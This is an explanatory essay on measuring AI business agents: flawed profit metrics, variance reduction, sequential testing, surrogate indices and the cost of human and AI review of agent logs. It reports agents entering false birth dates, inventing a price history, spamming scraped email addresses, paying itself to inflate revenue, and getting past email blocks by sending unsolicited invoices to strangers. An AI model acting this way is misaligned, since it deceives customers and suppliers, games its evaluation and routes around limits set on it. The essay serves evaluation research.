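Leaving out the cost of computation can make a large difference to profit in short trials. The fifteen businesses in MMM-Bench, the contest that an agent won without selling anything, lost $2,742 in total. Faisal notes that this excludes the cost of running the models. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents each used about $400 of computation in 72 hours, nearly eight times what they spent in cash. If the MMM-Bench agents also used about $400 each in their 77 hours, computation cost more than the recorded loss at 14 of the 15 businesses.

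Including the cost of computation could also change the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra finished $113 per business ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, so it would drop to second place if its computation cost over $113 more per business than Fable's. Fees for different models can easily differ by that much. Subtracting fees of $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol from their final balances in Vending-Bench 2 would shrink Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

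Other costs are missing because they are paid after profit is measured. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that delays paying a $1,000 bill until the day after the final count scores $1,000 more, even though it still owes the supplier. A fine can come even later, because an authority first has to discover the violation and prove it.

MMM-Bench ended too early to record the consequences of some of its agents' actions. Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not yet have, and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. A payment service could later close an account because of false details, and the business might then have to stop trading. Neither this risk nor Fable's caution affected the published losses.

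Damage to a reputation is even harder to record in the accounts. In Bottleneck Labs' later trial, an agent running on Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and repeatedly emailed them offers of a résumé-rewriting service. One recipient complained on the forum about getting roughly three emails a day. Such a complaint might drive away customers for years, but it cost the agent no money during its 72-hour run.

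The Grok agent paid itself $5. Bottleneck Labs excluded this payment and reported revenue of zero. If it had counted the payment, the agent would have ranked first by revenue.

### Widening the metric

One remedy is to include the missing costs in the metric. Business Arena, Pan and colleagues' simulated export shop, does this more than Vending-Bench 2. It fines agents for trading without permits and charges them for storing goods. It also counts unsold stock at a discount, so $2,000 of leftover goods adds $1,700 to the score, while the same goods add nothing in Vending-Bench 2.

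Without the fines, MiniMax M2.5 would have finished with about $72,600 and ranked tenth out of fifteen instead of last, if the other models' results had stayed the same. A metric that ignored permits would have made a reckless agent look merely below average.

Pan and colleagues also check whether the score rewards the right behavior by comparing strategies that use parts of the simulation as intended with strategies that neglect or misuse them. The agents have no access to the simulation's code or database, so they can't raise their scores by editing the accounts. These precautions make Business Arena's final figure more informative than a bank balance.

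But a wider metric can still contain the wrong amounts. The owner of the lamp shop could deduct an allowance for returns at the end of each month. If lamp shops normally take back 5% of what they sell, the allowance would be $300, and January would show a profit of $300 instead of the true $300 loss. The allowance is too small because this agent bought unusually bad lamps, which is what the owner needs to find out. The owner could count refunds accurately by waiting until customers can no longer return the lamps, but there is no set date by which all the losses from a damaged reputation will have appeared.

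Some harms have no obvious price. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents sent 2,797 emails. Counting the nuisance at one cent per email would add only $28 to the $360 they spent, but counting it at one dollar would add $2,797. Whoever designs the metric has to choose a figure, and that choice could decide which agent wins.

An agent can also choose to commit a violation and pay the fine. If an illegal sale earns $4,000 and the fine is $2,500, an agent that maximizes net worth should make the sale. A designer can raise the fine above any possible gain, but this only deters violations that the simulator detects. A missing permit is easy to detect because the simulator tracks which approvals the agent has. To fine Opus 5.5 for its invented price history, the simulator would have to recognize the claim in an email and compare it with what the agent had paid earlier, so calculating the metric would involve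 reading the agent's work. The simulator might also have to examine the agent's reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake by Andon Labs' rule.

When one harm is restricted, agents can also switch to another that nobody has thought of. In Bottleneck Labs' later trial, the Qwen 3.8 agent that invoiced strangers first advertised paid code reviews by email, until its email services blocked further messages. It then noticed that Stripe, a payment company, emails invoices to customers outside the agent's email limits. It reasoned that an invoice was a legitimate sales action and sent 50 of them, for $49 to $599 each. A metric with a charge for every unwanted email would have missed these invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run when it saw complaints from recipients. A designer who knows about the case could add a charge for unsolicited invoices too.

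## How can the evidence be strengthened without many more runs?

Telling two agents apart by profit takes about 16 × σ² ÷ δ² runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation of profit between runs and δ is the true difference in their average profit. An owner who can't pay for that many runs can try to reduce σ, stop as soon as the answer is clear, or get other evidence from the runs she already has.

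### Giving both agents the same market

When two agents run simulated shops in different markets, one may get a heat wave and the other a new tariff. Pairing means giving both agents the same market, so that the luck they share cancels when the owner subtracts one profit from the other. If each profit has a variance of σ² and the two have a correlation of ρ, their difference has this variance:

σ² + σ² − 2 × ρ × σ² = 2 × σ² × (1 − ρ)

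With separate markets, the correlation ρ is zero and the variance is 2 × σ². Pairing therefore multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured such correlations in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a program learned to set taxes. Sharma ran the simulation with and without a universal basic income from each of 22 seeds. The correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and in one comparison pairing made the confidence interval for output per person about ten times narrower. But the two versions differed in only one policy, and the results of two shop agents that buy different goods at different prices would probably be less correlated.

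Two runs with the same seed can also stop getting the same random events soon after the start. Most simulations of disease spread draw all their random numbers from one list, according to Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. If a simulated shop worked this way and the agent in one run sent a supplier an extra email, the simulator might use a random number to time the reply. Every later event would then get a different number, so the two shops would have different weather from that day on. Klein and colleagues gave each kind of decision its own list and restarted it from a known point at every time step. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

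Even a perfectly shared market doesn't remove the agents' own randomness. It would take 136 runs each to tell Business Arena's top two models apart, and that figure already includes the benefit of a shared market because all the leaderboard runs used one seed. If differences between markets added as much variance as the agents' own randomness, unpaired runs in random markets would take 272 per model. Pairing would reduce that only to 136.

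Pairing can make the comparison less precise when the agents compete for the same customers, as they do in Vending-Bench Arena. A sale for one agent is often a lost sale for the other, which can make their results negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.5, the difference between their results has 1.5 times the variance it would have without pairing.

### Taking turns in a real shop

An owner can compare two agents in the same shop by having them take turns, since only one can run it at a time. In a switchback experiment, she divides the year into periods and tosses a coin to decide which agent manages each one. Over many periods, both agents should get a similar share of holidays and rainy weeks.

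The difficulty is carry-over, where the effects of one agent's period last into the next. An agent that orders 6,000 napkins leaves most of them to its successor. An agent that sells off the stock without reordering looks excellent in its own weeks but leaves the next agent with empty shelves. Customers whom one agent treated badly stay away while the other is in charge. Carry-over can make two agents look more alike than they are, or even make the worse one look better.

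In the model of *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), the error of a plain switchback with carry-over shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error requires an experiment eight times as long, instead of four times as long without carry-over. Discarding data from a burn-in period after each switch helps considerably, but it leaves less data. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes a trade-off between frequent switches, which keep the two sides balanced over time, and longer periods, which let earlier effects fade.

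Suppose two agents run the invented shop, which has a standard deviation of $300 a week, and their true averages differ by $100. If each four-week period is randomly assigned to one agent and its first two weeks are discarded, a year leaves 26 usable weeks, or about 13 per agent. Even if those weeks were independent, the comparison would have a power of only about 14%. It would also rest on just 13 random assignments, one per period. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that such experiments can yield many observations but few independent assignments.

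The owner also has to guess how long carry-over lasts. According to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), distinguishing two possible durations can take an experiment more than 100 times as long as the carry-over. For a two-week effect, that is almost four years. Some effects may never fade, for example if a supplier catches one agent lying and closes the shop's account.

Stock is easier to account for than reputation because the owner can count it at each handover and credit the outgoing agent with its value. If she has several shops, she can also swap the agents between them, so that each agent manages every shop for a while and neither has the advantage of a better location. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* recommends combining several such experiments to increase statistical power.

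### Adjusting for earlier profits

An owner with forty shops could give each agent twenty of them at random, then correct the results for how well each shop did beforehand. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced this correction for website tests under the name CUPED:

adjusted profit = profit − θ × (earlier profit − average earlier profit)

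The best value of θ is the covariance of earlier and later profit divided by the variance of earlier profit. If θ is 0.7 and a shop used to earn $1,000 a month more than the average shop, the owner subtracts $700 from that shop's result. This favors neither agent on average, because the shops were assigned to agents at random. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the remaining variance as σ² × (1 − ρ²), where ρ here is the correlation between earlier and later profit.

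If shops' results before and during the test have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier results leaves 51% of the variance, so the owner needs about half as many shops. Deng and colleagues cut the variance by about 50% this way at the search engine Bing. The small firms that McKenzie examined had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.5 between periods, so the same adjustment would reduce the number of shops needed by only 9 to 25%.

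| Correlation | Runs still needed with pairing | Shops still needed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% |

Adjusting for earlier profits is impossible in contests like MMM-Bench, because a new business has none. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many website experiments also lack earlier data, or have data that is unrelated to the metric. Figures from the first week of the trial can't be used instead, because the agent has already influenced them. If the better agent attracts more visitors in that week, adjusting for visitors removes part of its advantage.

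In a simulation, a researcher could get the earlier figure by first running a fixed set of rules in each market and recording its profit. The rules cost nothing in model fees, and their profit would show how easy it is to make money in each market.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Ordinary statistical tests produce too many false alarms when people check them after every result, as they do when they stop an A/B test at the first good reading. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) develops a test that people can check after each observation, because its thresholds for stopping account for the repeated checks.

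The owner starts with two specific hypotheses, for instance that an agent makes a profit in 60% of its runs or in only 40%. After each run she calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the 60% hypothesis divided by their probability under the 40% hypothesis. She stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits:

upper limit = (1 − β) ÷ α

lower limit = β ÷ (1 − α)

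Here α is the chance of accepting 60% when 40% is true, and β is the chance of the opposite mistake. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. Each profit multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each loss divides it by 1.5. The rule is therefore to accept 60% once profits outnumber losses by seven, and to accept 40% once losses outnumber profits by four.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test takes about 25 runs on average if the agent is the better kind and 17 if it is the worse kind, compared with about 40 for a test of fixed size. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* puts the saving at 50% or more in many cases. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when either hypothesis is true. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to software agents. There, telling a success rate of 90% from one of 80%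 took about 109 trials with a test of fixed size, and an average of 52 with Wald's test if the agent was fine and 34 if it had got worse.

The test saves fewer runs when the agent's true rate of profitable runs lies between the two hypothesized rates, and it can even take more runs than a fixed plan. In the example above, it would take 28 runs on average for an agent with a true rate of exactly one half.

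The method also requires results to arrive one after another. That suits simulations and short tasks, but running a real shop for 25 consecutive years is not feasible. Andon Labs started all fifteen MMM-Bench businesses on the same day, so it could not have used early results to skip later runs. The owner can apply the same rule to paired runs by counting the markets in which one agent earned more than the other.

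### Using early signs instead of late profit

Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index for experiments whose real outcome takes too long to measure. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, defines it as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measurements. For example, the owner of a large chain could use the records of 200 past shops to work out how repeat purchases, refunds and empty shelves in the first month predict profit over the first year. She would then let two agents each run shops for a month and compare their predicted first-year profits.

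A surrogate index can work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), once more than a month had passed, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing a policy by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concluded from tests at Netflix that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more short tests was worth the loss of reliability.

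*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The compared groups must not differ in hidden ways, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must capture the agent's whole effect on later profit. They must also predict later profit in the new shops just as they did in the old ones.

Agents could easily violate the last two. An agent that lies to a supplier has low costs in the first month, which raises the index even if the supplier discovers the lie in the sixth. In shops run by people, few refunds may have meant satisfied customers, but an agent can also keep refunds low by not answering complaints. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that hidden factors that affect both early and late results can make the index overstate an effect. In the worst case, a change raises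 early engagement but lowers the number of customers who stay.

The method also needs a long history of comparable businesses from which to learn the prediction. Netflix has such a history, but the owner of a first agent-run shop has none.

### Tracing money and replaying decisions

A run has only one final profit but thousands of transactions. Pan and colleagues built tools for Business Arena that trace each gain or loss through the simulator's records to the action that caused it. In one case, two agents faced the same tariff increase. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, stopped selling to the United States, and later resumed on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff. That order contributed $2,136.48. MiniMax M2.5 resumed sales without checking the rate and left shipping and tariffs out of its minimum price, and its order lost $34.15.

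Tracing shows where the money came from, but not what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an agent sells its last ten lamps at a discount, making $5 profit on each. The records show a $50 gain. If ten other customers would have paid full price the next day, the agent gave up a larger profit, but the records don't show it because those sales never happened.

Pan and colleagues also built a way to save a run and restart it, so that evaluators can test what a different decision would have led to. The saved state includes the whole market, the agent's files and the exact messages in the model's context. An evaluator can let the original agent continue from that day, and also run a copy in which the agent makes a different decision or another model takes over. Each version starts with the same stock, debts and customers.

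Each version still needs several continuations because the agent is partly random, but the earlier part of the run no longer adds variation. If every day added equally to the variance, restarting a 30-day run after day 25 would leave one sixth of it. Detecting a given difference would then take one sixth as many runs, each one sixth as long, for a total of one thirty-sixth of the simulated days. The result would apply only to that decision in that situation and would miss any consequences after day 30.

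Pan and colleagues used restarts to search for better runs of Qwen 3.8 Max. They continued each saved business in three ways and kept the best two businesses overall. Choosing every five days produced a final net worth of $108,878, while choosing every day produced $93,111 with the same number of simulated days. They take this as evidence that the business that looks best after one day is often not the best in the long run. That is plausible, since goods take time to arrive and sell, but the evidence is weak because they compared only one search of each kind, and ordinary runs of this model have a standard deviation of about $51,000.

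In a real shop, evaluators can trace a result back to the agent's decisions, but they can't restart the shop from an earlier point to try a different decision. Tracing works for simple cases, such as a metal cube that Claudius sold for less than it had cost. It works less well for shared costs such as rent, and hardly at all for reputation. No record shows how many sales Andon Market would have lost if its staff had accepted Luna's plan to have no price tags.

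An owner can check whether a decision was typical of an agent by saving the messages and files it had before the decision and giving them to ten copies of the agent. If the agent ordered 6,000 napkins and nine of the copies do too, the order was typical. The copies can't show what a smaller order would have earned, because the owner can't recreate the same customers, suppliers and weather.

### What reading the work costs and what it catches

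Reading every word of a Vending-Bench 2 run takes 3,000 hours or more. At $100 an hour, that would cost at least $300,000, enough to pay for about 2,900 more runs with GPT-6 Sol, so nobody should read a whole run. Skipping most of the model's reasoning and spending one minute on each of the 3,000 to 6,000 messages would take 50 to 100 hours and cost $5,000 to $10,000.

Reading a random sample takes less effort and works well for common faults. If 3% of an agent's messages contain a fault, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only two of 5,000 messages contain lies, the chance falls to about 4%. For rare faults, it makes more sense to check where they would do the most damage, such as in price negotiations, refund requests and the largest payments.

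An AI model can read every log, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it is shown and told to check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted 300 faults in the logs of a simulated customer-service desk and added 100 clean logs. A fairly small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty logs, but also 33% of the clean ones. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged 86% of the faulty logs and none of the clean ones, though it was still bad at noticing invented promises in the reply. These logs were only about six steps long.

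AI judges seem to perform worse on longer logs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges on AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web tasks with expert verdicts. The judges recognized 84 to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of the logs, but only 18 to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues caution that length alone may not explain the drop, but the result is still a bad sign for business logs with thousands of messages.

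An AI judge can also flag a fault that never reaches the final result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic check failed none of the conversations. Yet in a larger set of 220, the AI judge's notes described a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring form had no category for problems such as a wrong shopping cart, and the final check did not use the scores anyway. An owner who reads an AI judge's notes as well as its verdicts may therefore find faults that the verdicts miss.

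Human readers miss defects too. Two people who independently read 80 of these conversations agreed on 90% of them, but the first found defects in 15, and the second found defects in only 8 of those 15, plus one other. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which labeled errors in agents' attempts at reasoning problems, an AI model agreed with people on 88.0% of the labels, and two people agreed with each other on 86.8%. Much of this agreement was that an error was absent. On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts only the errors somebody marked, the overlap was 0.61 between the AI and people and 0.55 between the two people.

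### Correcting many results by reading a few

People can save time by checking only what an AI has flagged, as the annotators did for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges. This removes false alarms but leaves the missed faults undiscovered. To correct for both, a person has to read some runs chosen at random, including ones the AI approved:

corrected share = AI's share + average of (expert's verdict − AI's verdict) in the runs the expert read

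Suppose an AI reads 200 runs and judges 80% of them sound. An expert then reads 25 of those runs, chosen at random, and agrees with the AI on 22 but finds that the other three, which the AI approved, are unsound. Subtracting that error rate of 3 in 25, or 12 percentage points, gives a corrected share of 68%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. If the expert read 25 runs without using the AI's judgments, the margin would be about 17 points, and reducing it to 12 would take roughly twice as much reading.

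Ameur and colleagues compared this kind of correction with the common practice of measuring an AI judge's error rates once and reusing them for every agent. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, reusing the error rates made the estimated success rates wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Having people read a random sample of runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. In two further tests, having them read 10 to 12% of the runs kept the average error to about 2 points or less. The owner has to read a sample from each agent, because the judge makes different mistakes on different agents' logs. She also needs wider margins of error if she wants to stop reading as soon as the answer looks clear. When ordinary 95% intervals were checked after every run, they contained the true value at every check in only about 54% of simulated audits.

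Reviewing a small sample of runs can also correct a profit figure. The invented lamp shop reported an average profit of $600 over 100 runs, but this left out refunds that arrived later. An expert could pick ten runs at random, read the complaints and estimate the refunds still to come. If these refunds average $900 per run, with a standard deviation of $300, the corrected average is a loss of $300, with a standard error of about $180.

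Using profit in place of the AI's verdict on whether a run was sound would help much less. If half of all runs are sound, and 60% of sound runs and 40% of unsound ones make a profit, the correlation between soundness and profit is only 0.2. By the same formula as for earlier profits, knowing the profit of every run would reduce the reading by only 4%.

### A budget for comparing two agents

Confirming the observed gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in MMM-Bench would take 24 businesses per model. Each business needs $1,000 of capital and runs for 77 hours, so the 48 businesses would need $48,000, but they could all run at the same time. Most of the capital would be recovered, with a total loss of about $7,000 if average losses stayed at $89 and $203 per business. Model fees might add $19,200 if each business used about $400 of computation, as Bottleneck Labs' agents did. The total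 cost would then be about $26,000.

At $100 an hour, the same $26,000 pays for 260 hours of an expert's time. If reading the important parts of one business's records takes ten hours, doing so for all ten businesses that Astra and Fable have already run would cost $10,000.

| Purchase | Approximate cost | What it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 new businesses per model | $26,000 | Whether one model loses less on average, with 80% power if the true gap is $113 | Why it loses less, and whether it behaved acceptably |
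| Expert reading of the ten existing businesses | $10,000 | What the agents did, which decisions were sensible, and whether they misled anyone | Which model would do better over many runs |
| 24 new businesses per model, AI reading of all 48, expert reading of 12 at random | $38,000 plus the AI reader's fees | Average losses, and a rough share of businesses with a given fault | Small differences between the models' fault rates |

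With the combined purchase in the last row, the expert reviews only six businesses per model. Even with a fairly accurate AI reader, the margin of error for each model's share of faulty businesses would be more than 20 percentage points. A sample this small is enough to show that an AI reader is very poor, but not to rank two similar agents by their conduct.

Having both models build the same business ideas could lower the cost of the new businesses by reducing how many are needed. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.5, 14 businesses per model would be enough instead of 24. The two businesses in each pair would have to advertise in different cities so that they didn't compete for the same customers. None of these options would show whether a particular advertisement or price caused a sale, which requires an A/B test.

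I would read the existing businesses before paying for new ones.
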